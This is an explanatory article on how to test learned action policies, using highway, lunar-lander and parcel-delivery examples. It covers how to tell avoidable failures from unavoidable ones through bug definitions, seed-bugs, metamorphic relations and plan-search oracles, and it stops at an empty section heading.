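# The test oracle problem for learned action policies: telling bad decisions from unavoidable failures

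## Policies, tests and the missing correct answer

An action policy is a function that picks an action for each state. A learned policy is produced by training, usually as a neural network, and such policies already play video games, land simulated spacecraft and steer simulated cars. Engineers test a policy by running it and watching for crashes or missed goals. A crash does not prove that the policy chose badly, because some situations end in a crash no matter which actions the policy picks. The test oracle problem for learned policies is how to tell failures that better actions would have prevented from unavoidable ones.

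Suppose a policy drives a car on a two-lane highway, with fast traffic in the left lane and slow traffic in the right. The other drivers hold their speed and never change lanes, but cars enter and leave the road at random. At each step the policy can move left, move right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. In one test the car closes on a slow vehicle in the right lane, pulls out to the left and hits a car there. Braking might have prevented the crash, or the gap ahead might already have been so short that all five actions led to a collision. Whether the crash was avoidable also depends on the moment from which it is judged, because a crash can almost never be avoided half a second before impact but may well be avoidable ten seconds before.

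Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, built this road as a small simulated game called Highway. They trained a policy for it by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries out actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. Reaching the end of the road earns 100 points and a crash loses 100, but a discount shrinks rewards that come late, so even the best possible drive scores only about 30. After 20,000 training episodes, their policy averaged 21. The nine-point gap combines slow but safe drives, crashes that the policy caused and crashes that no driver could have escaped, and the average does not show how much each contributed.

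### States, runs and failures

The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function T and a set of initial states. A state describes the whole situation at one instant, such as the position and speed of every car on the highway. For a state s and an action a, T(s, a) is a probability distribution over the possible next states. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on s and a, so the past matters only to the extent that the current state records it.

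A policy, written π, assigns an action π(s) to each state s. Eniser and colleagues consider only policies without memory or randomness, which always choose the same action in the same state. A run of π from a state s₀ is a sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on, where each action aᵢ is π(sᵢ) and each next state sᵢ₊₁ has nonzero probability under T(sᵢ, aᵢ). The tester specifies a failure condition, such as "the car has hit something". A run fails if any of its states meets that condition or, in tasks with a goal, if the run never reaches the goal. Because transitions are random, one policy can produce many different runs from the same state, and some may fail while others succeed.

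Testers rarely have T written out. They usually have a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and draws the next state at random according to T. Eniser and colleagues require a simulator that can start from any state the tester chooses and that accepts a random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random draws. With a fixed seed, taking the same action in the same state at the same step of a run always gives the same outcome. A tester can then replay a crash exactly, or go back and try a different action with the same seed.

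Engineers cannot rely on reading a learned policy instead of running it. They can inspect the rule for overtaking in a hand-written controller, but a network contains a great many numerical weights, none of which stands for that rule. Mathematical verification can prove properties of some networks, but a proof about a policy has to cover every state that a run might reach, and the number of these states tends to grow quickly with the length of the run. Running the policy takes only a simulator, and it also reveals faults that build up over several steps. Enişer (2025) notes in his doctoral thesis, *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models*, that most work on testing neural networks looks at a single call of the network, as when a classifier labels one image, while people judge a policy by the outcome of a whole sequence of calls. The classifier's test images also come with correct labels,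 but nobody has labelled the states of a highway with the correct action.

### The oracle problem in software

Software testers call this difficulty the oracle problem. A test needs an input and a way to judge the output. The procedure for judging the output has been called a test oracle since 1978, and the oracle problem is the lack of a usable one. In 1982, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker wrote about programs she called non-testable, which people write to find answers they do not already have. For example, anyone can check that the roads on a route planner's proposed route exist, but checking that no shorter route exists takes about as much work as finding the shortest one. Learned policies present the same problem because their developers train them to find good actions that the developers have not worked out themselves.

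*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 694 publications and sorted them by where the oracle comes from. Some testers have a formal specification to check against. Others derive an oracle from another source, such as a second version of the program written by an independent team. If the two versions disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Some faults are so obvious that the tester needs no specification. For example, when the operating system shuts down a program for trying to use memory that does not belong to it, that is nearly always an error, whatever the program was for. Barr and colleagues call a check for such events an implicit oracle. Fuzzing, which feeds a program masses of random input, depends on implicit oracles.

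A car crash is less clearly a fault than a program crash. A program can nearly always avoid crashing, if only by rejecting the input, but a car has to deal with whatever traffic it meets. Barr and colleagues warn that implicit oracles are not universal, because behaviour that is abnormal for one system or in one context may be normal in another.

Their survey also supplies two terms that are easy to misread when applied to policies. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. An oracle that raises an alarm only over real faults and accepts everything else is therefore complete, even if it misses nine faults in ten. Most oracles for learned policies aim for completeness in this sense. They confirm some bugs, where a bug is roughly a state from which another policy would do better, but the absence of an alarm is little evidence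 that a policy has no bugs.

### Metamorphic testing

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposes a derived oracle that needs neither a specification nor a second program. The tester takes a test that the program has apparently passed and builds new tests from it, chosen so that the outputs must be related in a known way. The tester can check this relation without knowing the correct output for any of the tests.

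*Datamorphic Testing* (2019) uses the sine function as its typical example. For every number x, sin(x) = sin(π − x), where π is the number 3.14159… and not a policy. If a program returns 0.8415 for the input 1, the tester may not know whether that is right. The tester then enters π − 1, about 2.1416, and gets 0.8390. The two outputs should be equal but differ, so the program is faulty. The equation is called a metamorphic relation, 1 is the source input, and 2.1416 is the follow-up input.

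A failed check does not reveal which of the two outputs is wrong (here it is the second, but the tester does not know that). Passing is also weak evidence of correctness, because a program that always returned sin(x) + 0.1 would satisfy the relation for every x and be wrong every time. Testers therefore use several relations and many source inputs. The method has spread well beyond research, and *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports that an ISO/IEC/IEEE standard now includes it.

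An example from the 1998 paper is closer to action policies. A program computes shortest paths in a network whose links work in both directions. The distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x, so the tester can swap the two ends and run the program again. The tester can also pick a junction on the returned path and compute the two legs separately. Their lengths must add up to the original distance, which holds for one-way links too. Chen and colleagues planted a typical error in such a program, making it overwrite the old distance with the new one instead of keeping the smaller. For the route from c to a in a small network, the program returned a path with a plausible length of 34. Swapping the ends and splitting the path into legs exposed the error.

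The hard part for policies is finding a relation. Researchers have tested driving systems with rules such as "reduce speed by 25 per cent in rain", but writing such a rule requires knowing how the correct action changes with the weather. Eniser and colleagues avoid needing that knowledge by comparing how well a policy does in two states, one known to be easier than the other.

### Stress testing and its assumption

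Much of the research on testing automated systems concentrates on finding failures and leaves the oracle question aside. Falsification starts from a requirement, such as "never collide", and searches for circumstances in which the system violates it. Stress testing is a similar method that searches for the environment behaviour hardest on the system. The tester leaves the system unchanged and lets a search algorithm control its surroundings, such as when other cars pull in, how hard the wind blows and how inaccurate a sensor reading is. The algorithm runs a trial and scores it by how close the system came to failing, for example by the smallest distance to another car. It then changes the circumstances, keeps the changes that bring the system closer to failure, and repeats the process until the system fails.

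Each failure found counts as a fault of the system. Enişer objects that this assumes a correctly designed system can always avoid the failure condition, and he credits Steinmetz and colleagues with pointing out this problem in 2021.

The assumption is often reasonable. An engineer who specifies an automatic brake can work out that the car is physically able to stop within 20 metres from 50 kilometres an hour on a dry road. If the tests stay within those conditions, a longer stop is a fault of the brake or its controller, and the tests don't need a more sophisticated oracle. For some other purposes, fault doesn't matter. An insurer who wants to know how often a fleet will crash has to count every crash, including the unavoidable ones.

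The assumption misleads when the search can set up conditions that nobody has shown to be survivable. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool for testing learned policies and illustrates it with a spaceship that has to land. A search looks for starting conditions that make the landing fail, such as unusually high altitude or minimal fuel, and the oracle checks whether the ship lands without crashing or running out of fuel. With too little fuel, no sequence of thruster firings can land the ship safely, but the oracle still reports a failure. Users can supply their own testing methods, so this weakness is in the example, not the software. The search makes the problem worse, because an algorithm rewarded for producing failures will drift towards hopeless situations, which produce them most reliably.

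How much this matters depends on the task, but one measurement suggests it can matter a lot. Eniser and colleagues also tested a policy for LunarLander, a standard game in which a two-legged craft has to settle on uneven ground. The policy was good, with an average reward of 175 out of a possible 200. They generated test states by random walks of up to 25 steps, then used search to examine the states from which the policy crashed. At least half of those crashes were unavoidable. This figure applies to the states they tested, not to lunar landings in general, because a random walk can leave the craft falling fast near the ground before the policy takes over. Still, a developer who treated every crash in the collection as a defect would have spent at least half the effort on crashes the policy could not have avoided.

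### Plans and their costs

Many studies of policy testing use classical planning, a branch of AI in which actions are deterministic and the question of avoidability is especially simple to state. A state assigns a value to each of a fixed list of variables, such as the location of each truck and parcel. An action has a precondition that must hold before it can be applied, an effect that changes some of the variables, and a cost. The goal specifies the values that some variables must have at the end. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from a given state to the goal, and its cost is the sum of its actions' costs. The cost of the lowest-cost plan from a state s is written h*(s). If no plan exists, h*(s) is infinite and s is a dead end. The star distinguishes the exact value from an estimate, which is usually written h.

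Suppose a truck is in town B, and a parcel in town A has to get to town C. Driving from B to A costs 2, driving from A to C costs 4, and loading and unloading cost 1 each. If no other route is cheaper, the cheapest plan is to drive to A, load, drive to C and unload, so h* is 2 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 8. A policy that reaches A through a fourth town, at a cost of 6 instead of 2, delivers the parcel for 12, which is 4 more than necessary. Another policy drives to A and returns to B without loading. This puts it back in its initial state, and because it always takes the same action in a given state, it will drive between the two towns forever.

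Most experiments on testing planning policies use an Action Schema Network, or ASNet, as the policy. Sam Toyer and colleagues introduced this type of neural network in 2018. Its layers alternate between units for actions and units for facts about the state, and an action unit is linked to a fact unit only if the action involves that fact. All actions of one kind share the same weights, so a network trained on small delivery tasks can also be used on tasks with more trucks and parcels.

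A tester who knew h*(s) could judge any run from s by subtraction. In the parcel example, the tester can find h*(s) by looking at the map. But twenty yes-or-no variables allow more than a million states, and a hundred allow about 10³⁰. To compute h*(s) in a task of that size, the tester has to solve the task optimally from s, which the policy was meant to make unnecessary.

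## When a failure counts as the policy's fault

*Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues, 2022) treats a policy as at fault only if some other policy would have done better. V^π(s) is the value of following policy π from state s, and V*(s) is the best value that any policy can attain from s. The state s is a bug in π if the gap between them, |V^π(s) − V*(s)|, is greater than zero. A bug is therefore a state from which the policy does worse than it could have, rather than a mistake in the code as in ordinary software.

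Which policy is "better" depends on the testing objective, which is how the tester measures a policy's performance. Under the goal objective, V^π(s) is 1 if the run from s reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, and larger values are better. Under the cost objective, V^π(s) is the total cost of the run if it reaches the goal and infinity otherwise, and smaller values are better. To test for a failure condition such as a collision, the tester can set V^π(s) to 1 if the run avoids the condition and 0 otherwise. A bug is then a state from which π fails but another policy would not, so the failure is avoidable.

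In the parcel example, the optimal plan cost 8 and one policy delivered the parcel at a cost of 12. For that policy, the initial state is a bug under the cost objective, with a gap of 4, but not under the goal objective, because the parcel arrives. The policy that drives back and forth without loading has a bug under both objectives. If a landslide cuts off town C, no policy can deliver the parcel, so V*(s) is 0 under the goal objective and even the back-and-forth policy has no bug there. Under the cost objective, both values are infinite, so their difference is undefined. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) avoids the subtraction by defining s as a bug if the policy's cost is greater than h*(s). Under that definition, s is not a bug when both are infinite.

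These measures differed widely in two of the planning tasks that Steinmetz and colleagues used. In Spanner, a worker walks down a one-way corridor and has to collect enough single-use spanners on the way to tighten the nuts at the end. The test pools held about 143 states on average, and the ASNet policy reached the goal from only about 3 of them. The researchers wrote a special procedure to decide whether a Spanner state is solvable, and it showed that none of these failures was avoidable. In Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, the policy reached the goal from every state in the pool. It therefore had no bugs under the goal objective, but a tool that searches for lower-cost plans found one for about 90 per cent of the states.

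The cost objective therefore covers much more than avoidable failure, and a tester may not want to call every detour a bug. Steinmetz and colleagues argue that the testing objective need not match the training objective. A driving policy is trained to be both fast and safe. Safety is essential, but a learned policy cannot be expected to find the quickest route every time, so testing for collisions alone is reasonable. If the tester does use costs, the size of the excess matters more than whether there is one, because a delivery that costs one per cent too much and one that costs ten times too much are both bugs under the definition.

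### Judging what follows from a state

A state can be a bug even if the policy's action in that state is good, because the value V^π(s) depends on the whole run and the mistake may come many steps later. A policy can choose an action that belongs to some optimal policy in every state and still never reach the goal. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore reject the perhaps more natural definition of a bug as a state in which the policy picks a bad action, meaning one that belongs to no optimal policy.

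Their counterexample has two states, s₁ and s₂, and a goal. Action b leads from either state straight to the goal, and action a leads from each state to the other. The tester uses the goal objective, so costs don't matter. Choosing a in s₁ is fine, because the policy can still reach the goal by choosing b in s₂. Choosing a in s₂ is likewise fine if the policy chooses b in s₁. But a policy that chooses a in both states moves between them forever and never reaches the goal, even though each choice belongs to some optimal policy.

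The same problem shows up in the Bellman equation, which relates the value of each state to the values of its successors. When an action has only one possible outcome and action costs are ignored, the equation reduces to a simple rule that a state's value under a policy must equal the value of the next state. For the looping policy, this gives V(s₁) = V(s₂) and V(s₂) = V(s₁), which hold if both values are 1 or if both are 0. The true value is 0, but a tester who checks only that each step preserves the value cannot rule out 1.

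This problem does not arise if every action has a positive cost. Suppose a and b each cost 1. From s₁, choosing b costs 1 and choosing a followed by b costs 2, so a is no longer optimal and the local check detects the mistake. The check is still unreliable when some actions have zero cost, or when the objective in a random environment is to maximise the probability of reaching the goal.

When a policy is judged on whole runs, every solvable state on a run that never reaches the goal counts as a bug. In a deterministic task, if one state on the run is solvable, so is every earlier state, because the policy's own actions lead from the earlier state to the later one. If the run ends in a dead end, every state before the first dead-end state is therefore a bug. The remaining states are not bugs, because no policy could reach the goal from them.

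One bad decision can thus produce many bugs in a row, so the number of bugs is a poor measure of the number of mistakes. Steinmetz and colleagues also counted regions, which are connected groups of bug states. In Blocksworld, where the policy has to restack blocks, nearly two thirds of the test states were bugs under the goal objective, but they fell into fewer than eight regions per task on average. Finding the decision responsible is a separate problem, because the definition of a bug doesn't identify it.

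### Bugs in random environments

For environments with random events, such as the highway, Eniser and colleagues compare failure probabilities. P(π, s) is the probability that a run of π from s fails, and P*(s) is the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from s. The state s is a bug in π if P(π, s) > P*(s).

A policy has a bug in a state if another policy would crash less often from that state. A policy that crashes in 12 per cent of its runs therefore has a bug if another would crash in only 10 per cent, but a policy that crashes in 60 per cent has no bug there if no other policy crashes less often. "Avoidable" now means that the failure rate could have been lower, and it may be impossible to tell which individual crashes were avoidable.

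Small gaps are also hard to measure. Eniser and colleagues estimate a failure probability by running the policy 50 times. If the true probability is 10 per cent, the estimate's standard error is about 4 percentage points, so 50 runs cannot distinguish 10 per cent from 12. The tester also still doesn't know P*(s), which takes the most computation to find.

Eniser and colleagues propose the seed-bug, which takes less computation to check and makes the environment repeatable by fixing the random seed. The run of π from s with seed r is a seed-bug if it fails and some other policy, started from s with the same seed, succeeds. A seed-bug is therefore a property of a single run rather than of a state, as a bug is. In a deterministic environment the two coincide, since each policy has only one run from each state.

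Fixing the seed is common in testing. For instance, *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a test case as a starting state and a key that determines all the simulator's random draws. Its test oracle marks each run as pass or fail but does not check whether a failure was avoidable. A failure counts as a seed-bug only if it was avoidable under the same seed, and one fixed sequence of random events is far easier to search than all possible sequences.

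But an optimal policy can have seed-bugs. Suppose a policy must choose once between action A, which fails 10 per cent of the time, and action B, which fails 50 per cent of the time. The outcomes are independent, and the seed determines both. The policy rightly chooses A.

| Outcome under the seed | Share of all seeds | Verdict on the policy that chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds, B succeeds | 45% | success |
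| A succeeds, B fails | 45% | success |
| A fails, B succeeds | 5% | seed-bug |
| A fails, B fails | 5% | failure, but no seed-bug |

The policy fails in 10 per cent of runs, and B would have succeeded in half of those. Half of the policy's failures are therefore seed-bugs, even though no policy has a lower failure rate and the state is not a bug. With four independent alternatives like B, 15 out of 16 failures would be seed-bugs, because at least one alternative would have succeeded. A lottery is the extreme case, because every losing choice is a seed-bug (other numbers would have won) and no way of choosing numbers is better than any other.

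Testing can also miss a real bug. A policy that chooses B is at fault because it fails in 50 per cent of runs when 10 per cent is attainable, but a tester who tries only one seed has an even chance of seeing no failure.

For these reasons, Enişer calls the seed-bug only a "pragmatical proxy" for the bug. He and his colleagues found that most of the seed-bugs their oracle reported in their test games came from states that were bugs, but the definition doesn't guarantee this in other environments.

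### Foresight and hindsight

The trouble with a seed-bug is that the tester may choose the better policy after seeing how the random events turn out, and may choose a different one for each seed. The tested policy has to make one choice for all seeds, before the events happen.

Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, illustrate the difference with a sailor who has to pick one of two routes before knowing the wind. In an east wind, which has a probability of 0.49, the first route takes 100 units of time and the second takes 1. In a west wind, they take 50 and 51. The first route takes 0.49 × 100 + 0.51 × 50 = 74.5 on average and the second takes 26.5, so a sailor who wants short trips should always take the second. But the first route is one unit faster in a west wind, so judging each trip in hindsight would fault the best possible policy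 on 51 per cent of trips.

The example also shows that whether a policy has a bug depends on the testing objective. Suppose the sailor fails if the trip takes more than 50 units. The first route then succeeds only in a west wind (51 per cent of the time) and the second only in an east wind (49 per cent). A policy that is optimal for average duration has a small bug under this deadline.

Choosing with knowledge of the future can never be worse than choosing without it, because a planner can always ignore that knowledge. *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) uses this fact to bound what any real policy can achieve. If the random events are fixed and known in advance, the environment is effectively deterministic. Averaging the best results over many such fixed futures gives an optimistic bound, a value that no policy can beat. Suppose the choice is between actions A and B. A planner that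 knows the outcomes fails only when both actions would fail, which happens in 5 per cent of runs. The best real policy fails in 10 per cent, and no policy that must choose before the outcomes are known can close that 5-point gap.

Testers can correct much of this by choosing the alternative policy before they draw the seeds, then counting both its wins and its losses. The policy that chooses B beats the policy that chooses A on 5 per cent of seeds and loses to it on 45 per cent. The 40-point gap equals the difference between their failure rates. A seed-bug search records only the 5 per cent. Counting both still requires many seeds and a specific alternative policy, so it takes more effort than finding a seed-bug.

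Averaging over many futures can still overrate a choice if the planner sees ahead in each one. For example, a driver might choose between a main road that is passable 80 per cent of the time and a side road that leads to a fork, where one of the two branches, picked at random, is blocked out of sight. The driver has to guess at the fork and gets through half the time, but a planner that sees ahead always takes the open branch. Its average success rate on the side road is therefore 100 per cent, which makes the side road look better than the main road even though it is worse for the driver.

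How serious this is depends on the task. Sinclair and colleagues built policies that rank actions by their average results under perfect foresight. In a simulated hiring problem with ten applicants, such a policy scored 4.95 on average, while the optimum was 5.09. In an airline booking problem with 100 requests, it earned 37.27, while the optimum was 39.03. They also prove that in some tasks the loss grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

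Sinclair and colleagues consider only problems where the decisions do not affect the random events, just as the sailor's route does not affect the wind. Both routes can then be compared under the same random events. This comparison is less clear in LunarLander, because firing an engine produces a random amount of force. If the policy had fired a different engine, the simulator would have used its random draw for a different purpose. A fixed seed still makes both runs repeatable, but whether another policy "would have succeeded" then depends partly on how the simulator uses its random numbers.

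### What the policy could see

So far, both the policy and the best policy in the comparison have seen the whole state. Many real policies see less. Suppose a car approaches the brow of a hill on a two-lane road, and a fallen tree blocks one lane just beyond it. The tree lies in the left lane in 80 per cent of cases and in the right lane in the other 20. Assume for now that the car cannot stop in time. It has to pick a lane before it can see the tree, and the policy keeps right.

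When the tree lies on the right, a policy that reads the full state, including the tree's position, moves left and survives. The tested policy fails with probability 1 where 0 is attainable, so the state is a bug by the definition of Eniser and colleagues. But a policy that sees only what the car sees cannot tell this case from the others. If it moves left here, it also moves left in the 80 per cent of cases where the tree is on the left. Keeping right is therefore the best choice for such a policy, and the crash is bad luck.

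To reach this verdict, the tester has to judge all the states that look alike to the policy together, weighted by how often they occur. A formula in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) splits the average gap between a policy and one that always knows the true situation into the policy's shortfall against the best single policy and an irreducible part that no policy can remove. A policy that always keeps left crashes in 80 per cent of cases, while a policy that knows where the tree is never crashes. Of this 80-point gap, 60 points are the shortfall against keeping right and 20 are irreducible. For the policy that keeps right, the entire 20-point gap is irreducible.

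A policy can be at fault for a crash even when visibility is poor. If the car can slow down before the brow and stop when the tree comes into view, some policy with the same observations can avoid every crash. Keeping right at full speed is then a fault under either comparison.

The verdict can even depend on how the simulator is programmed. One simulator might place the tree at the start of the run and store its position in the state, while another might draw the position at random when the car reaches the brow. The car's view and its chances are the same in both. In the first simulator, P*(s) is 0 when the tree is on the right, because the best policy is allowed to use the stored position. In the second, the position does not exist yet when the car picks its lane, so P*(s) is 20 per cent and keeping right is not a bug. *DESPOT* (2016), which presents a planning method for agents that see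 only part of the state, relies on the same relation, since assuming that the agent sees everything gives an optimistic bound on what it can achieve.

A gap that no policy can close can also misdirect effort. In *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) study training methods that pick the practice environments with the largest gap, which they call regret. In their example, two T-shaped mazes look identical to the agent, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Reaching the goal earns 1 and choosing wrongly earns −1, so an agent that guesses gets 0 on average and has a gap of 1 in each maze. The agent could still learn to solve ordinary mazes, but the gap there is at most 0.9, so a method that always picks the largest gap keeps training the agent on the two T-mazes, where it has nothing left to learn. A developer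 who sorts bugs by gap size would have the same problem.

To compare a policy only with others that have the same view, the tester needs to know how often each hidden situation occurs, and a pool of randomly generated test states does not supply realistic frequencies. The tester also has to decide whether the alternative policy may have a memory. Memory cannot improve the best possible result for a policy that observes the full state, since the current state already contains everything relevant, but it can help a great deal when the view is partial. For example, a policy with memory could use the fact that the tree was visible from further back, before the hill hid it.

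The right comparison therefore depends on what the developer can change. A developer who can only retrain the network should compare it with policies that receive the same inputs, because retraining cannot supply information the inputs lack. A developer designing the whole car may want to compare the network with a policy that has complete information about the scene, since this shows how many crashes a better sensor might prevent. Regulators of automated driving instead compare the system with a model of a competent, careful human driver.

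## Confirming a bug by finding a better run

A tester who has settled which alternative policies count still has to find out whether one of them does better from a given state. Steinmetz and colleagues call this the bug confirmation problem, and they point out that any procedure that solves it can also decide whether a planning task is solvable. Any planning task can be given an extra action, "wait", that has zero cost and changes nothing. If the task doesn't start at the goal, a policy that always waits never reaches it. Under the goal objective, the initial state is therefore a bug exactly when the task has a plan. Under the cost objective, if a policy delivers a parcel at a cost of 14, its initial state is a bug exactly when some plan has a cost below 14.

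### How hard the exact answer is

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, with no limit on time. "Complete" means that planning is among the hardest problems in the class, so a fast method for planning would give a fast method for all the others. Computer scientists generally assume that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

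One half of the proof shows that a modest amount of memory is enough. A task with n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ states, and since a shortest plan never visits a state twice, it has at most 2ⁿ − 1 actions. With a hundred variables, the plan could be far too long to write down, so Bylander's procedure doesn't write it down. To find out whether some plan of at most N actions leads from state S₁ to state S₂, it tries every state as the halfway point and checks each half the same way. Each level of halving requires the computer to remember about one more state, so a task with a hundred variables needs memory for about a hundred states. The procedure is far too slow to be practical, because each level may involve trying all 2¹⁰⁰ states.

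The other half shows that planning is as hard as any other problem in the class. In *Computational Complexity of Planning*, a set of lecture slides, Helmert and Röger (2025) build a planning task that imitates a computer with limited memory. The variables record the machine's internal state, the position of its reading head and the symbol in each memory cell. Each action carries out one step of the computation, and the goal is that the machine accepts its input. A plan exists exactly when the machine accepts, so a general planner must be able to determine the result of any such computation. Helmert and Röger show that deciding whether a plan exists within a given cost is also PSPACE-complete. They add that if actions can have several outcomes and the planner can observe the full state, the problem is EXP-complete, so it provably takes exponential time in the worst case. It is harder still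 when the planner can observe only part of the state.

Planning remains hard even when actions are simple. Bylander showed that it is PSPACE-complete even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. With one of each, it is still NP-hard, so no known method solves all cases quickly. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) report in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS_1^1* that the exact complexity of this case remains open.

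All these results concern the worst case, and particular tasks can be much easier. In Blocksworld, a policy can always solve the task by putting every block on the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up. A tester therefore knows without any search that a policy that fails could have succeeded. But finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, so the tester has no comparably easy way to decide whether a successful policy took more steps than necessary.

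Exact bug confirmation mostly defeats the purpose of testing a learned policy, because developers have the most reason to train one where planning is infeasible. If an exact oracle could run on those tasks, a planner could solve them and nobody would need the policy. A planner that is too slow for real-time control can still serve as an oracle, since a policy may have to answer within a fraction of a second while a test can run all night. ASNets also work on tasks of different sizes, so a tester can check the small ones exactly. For the large tasks, Steinmetz and colleagues look for oracles that confirm some bugs and give no verdict on the rest.

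### What bounds can prove

Planning research offers many ways to bound h*(s) without computing it, and bounds alone might be enough to expose a bad policy. Suppose the parcel has to get from town A to town C and the truck is in a fourth town, D. The roads from D to A and from D to B cost 3 each. The policy takes a long detour from D and delivers the parcel at a total cost of 14.

The tester knows that the policy delivers from B for 8. Driving from D back to B and delivering from there would therefore cost 3 + 8 = 11. This is an achievable bound, written H(s), because a known plan attains it. The tester can also work out an optimistic bound, h(s). The truck has to enter A by some road, and the cheapest costs 2. Loading, driving to C and unloading cost at least another 6, so every plan costs at least 8. The best plan is to drive straight from D to A and costs 9, but suppose the tester has not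 found it. The values lie on a number line in this order:

| 8 | 9 | 11 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| optimistic bound h(s) | best possible cost V*(s), unknown to the tester | known plan H(s) | the policy's cost V^π(s) |

By Proposition 8 of Steinmetz and colleagues, if H(s) is better than V^π(s), then s is a bug, and the gap |V^π(s) − V*(s)| is at least |V^π(s) − H(s)|. In the example, the best possible cost is at most 11, so the policy's cost of 14 is at least 3 too high. Under the goal objective, any plan that reaches the goal proves that a failed run was avoidable.

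The optimistic bound cannot replace the known plan in confirming a bug. If a tester knows only that every plan costs at least 8, the best plan might still cost 14, the same as the policy's run, which would make the policy optimal. A known plan that costs 17 doesn't confirm a bug either, because it may just be a bad plan. The bound of 8 does show that the policy's cost exceeds the optimum by at most 6. A bound of 14 would have shown that the policy was optimal, and optimistic bounds can prove a failure unavoidable in the same way.

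Steinmetz and colleagues then asked whether comparing two states helps. Let s₀ be the state with the truck in B, and let s be the state with the truck in D. If the policy's gap is larger in s than in s₀, the gap in s must be greater than zero, so s is a bug. The tester might be able to show that the gap is larger in s without knowing its size in either state.

Between s₀ and s, the policy's cost rises by 6, from 8 to 14. The best possible cost is at least 8 in s₀ and at most 11 in s, so it rises by at most 3. The policy's cost has risen by more than the task's difficulty can explain, which confirms the bug. But this calculation uses the plan that costs 11, which had already confirmed the bug without any comparison. Without that plan, the cheapest known plan from s is the policy's own, at 14. The best possible cost might then have risen by 14 − 8 = 6, exactly as much as the policy's, so the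 comparison does not confirm the bug. A better optimistic bound for s₀ would not help, because the policy itself delivers from s₀ for 8 and no such bound can exceed that.

Comparing s with a harder state has the same problem. Suppose that every plan from some remote town costs at least 20 and that the policy delivers from there for 21. Between that state and s, the best possible cost falls by at least 20 − 11 = 9, while the policy's cost falls by only 7, so the gap widens again. This argument also depends on the 11. With 14 in its place, the guaranteed fall is only 6, which is less than the policy's 7.

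In general, if comparing two states through their optimistic and achievable bounds confirms a bug, then Proposition 8 also confirms it using only the same bounds for s (Theorem 12). Steinmetz and colleagues call this result disappointing because it means optimistic bounds add nothing directly and the tester has to find a better run.

However, the theorem does not limit how the tester obtains the bounds. The 11 came from a link between two states, formed by a road from D to B and a policy run from B. When a tester knows such a link, a run from one state can supply an achievable bound for the other, and the metamorphic oracles for policies rely on this. Optimistic bounds can also speed up the search for a better run. A search for a plan below 14 can drop any partial plan once its cost so far plus an optimistic bound on the remaining cost reaches 14.

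Both results also assume that the tester knows V^π(s) exactly. In a deterministic task, running the policy once gives this value. In a random environment, the tester has to estimate it from many runs, so a better alternative is statistical evidence of a bug rather than proof.

### Searching for a better run

An oracle that searches for a better run can use rough estimates and skip most of the possibilities, because the tester can check any plan it finds by replaying the actions, confirming that they reach the goal and adding up their costs. These shortcuts only affect how many bugs the oracle misses.

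If the policy reaches the goal, its plan is a good starting point for finding a cheaper one. *Action Elimination and Plan Neighborhood Graph Search* (Nakhost and Müller, 2010) describes two ways to improve an existing plan, which the tool Aras combines. Action elimination repeatedly removes sets of unnecessary actions. For example, if a truck loads a parcel, unloads it and loads it again, action elimination can remove the unloading and the second loading. Plan neighbourhood graph search explores the states around those the plan visits, builds a graph from them and extracts the cheapest path to the goal. In the parcel example, it could find the direct road from D to A that the policy did not take. If Aras returns a cheaper plan, the starting state is a bug under the cost objective. Aras cannot be used on a run that never reaches the goal, because there is no plan to improve.

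Steinmetz and colleagues' own Lookahead oracle handles both cases. It tries every sequence of up to two actions from the test state and then hands control back to the policy. If one of these runs costs less than the original, or reaches the goal where the original failed, the state is a bug. In the earlier example, the policy drives between A and B forever without loading the parcel. One of the sequences the oracle tries is driving from B to A and loading. If the policy then drives to C and unloads, the failure was avoidable. The method works well for an isolated mistake near the test state. It finds nothing if the policy needs three unusual actions in a row, or if the policy repeats the same mistake later in the run.

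Enforced hill climbing can search for a plan without using the policy. It estimates each state's distance from the goal by solving a simplified task in which facts that have become true stay true. From the current state, it searches outwards until it finds a state with a smaller estimate, moves there, and starts again. This often leads to a plan quickly. But the estimate can be wrong, and since the search never undoes a move, one wrong move can leave it in a dead end. Eisenhut and colleagues use this method for runs that fail and Aras for runs that succeed, so one oracle covers both.

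They also tried full planners as oracles, including A*, a search method that always returns an optimal plan if it has a suitable optimistic bound and enough time and memory. If A* finishes, its answer is exact, so it can rule out a bug as well as confirm one. The other searches in this group can only confirm bugs, because they may miss a better plan.

Search doesn't require a written-out planning task either. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) uses a depth-limited search to decide whether an agent's task is solvable. Its planner has no model of the environment and only observes which state a sequence of actions leads to. If the search finds no solution, the task may be impossible, or the shortest solution may be longer than the depth limit.

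### When every action can be undone

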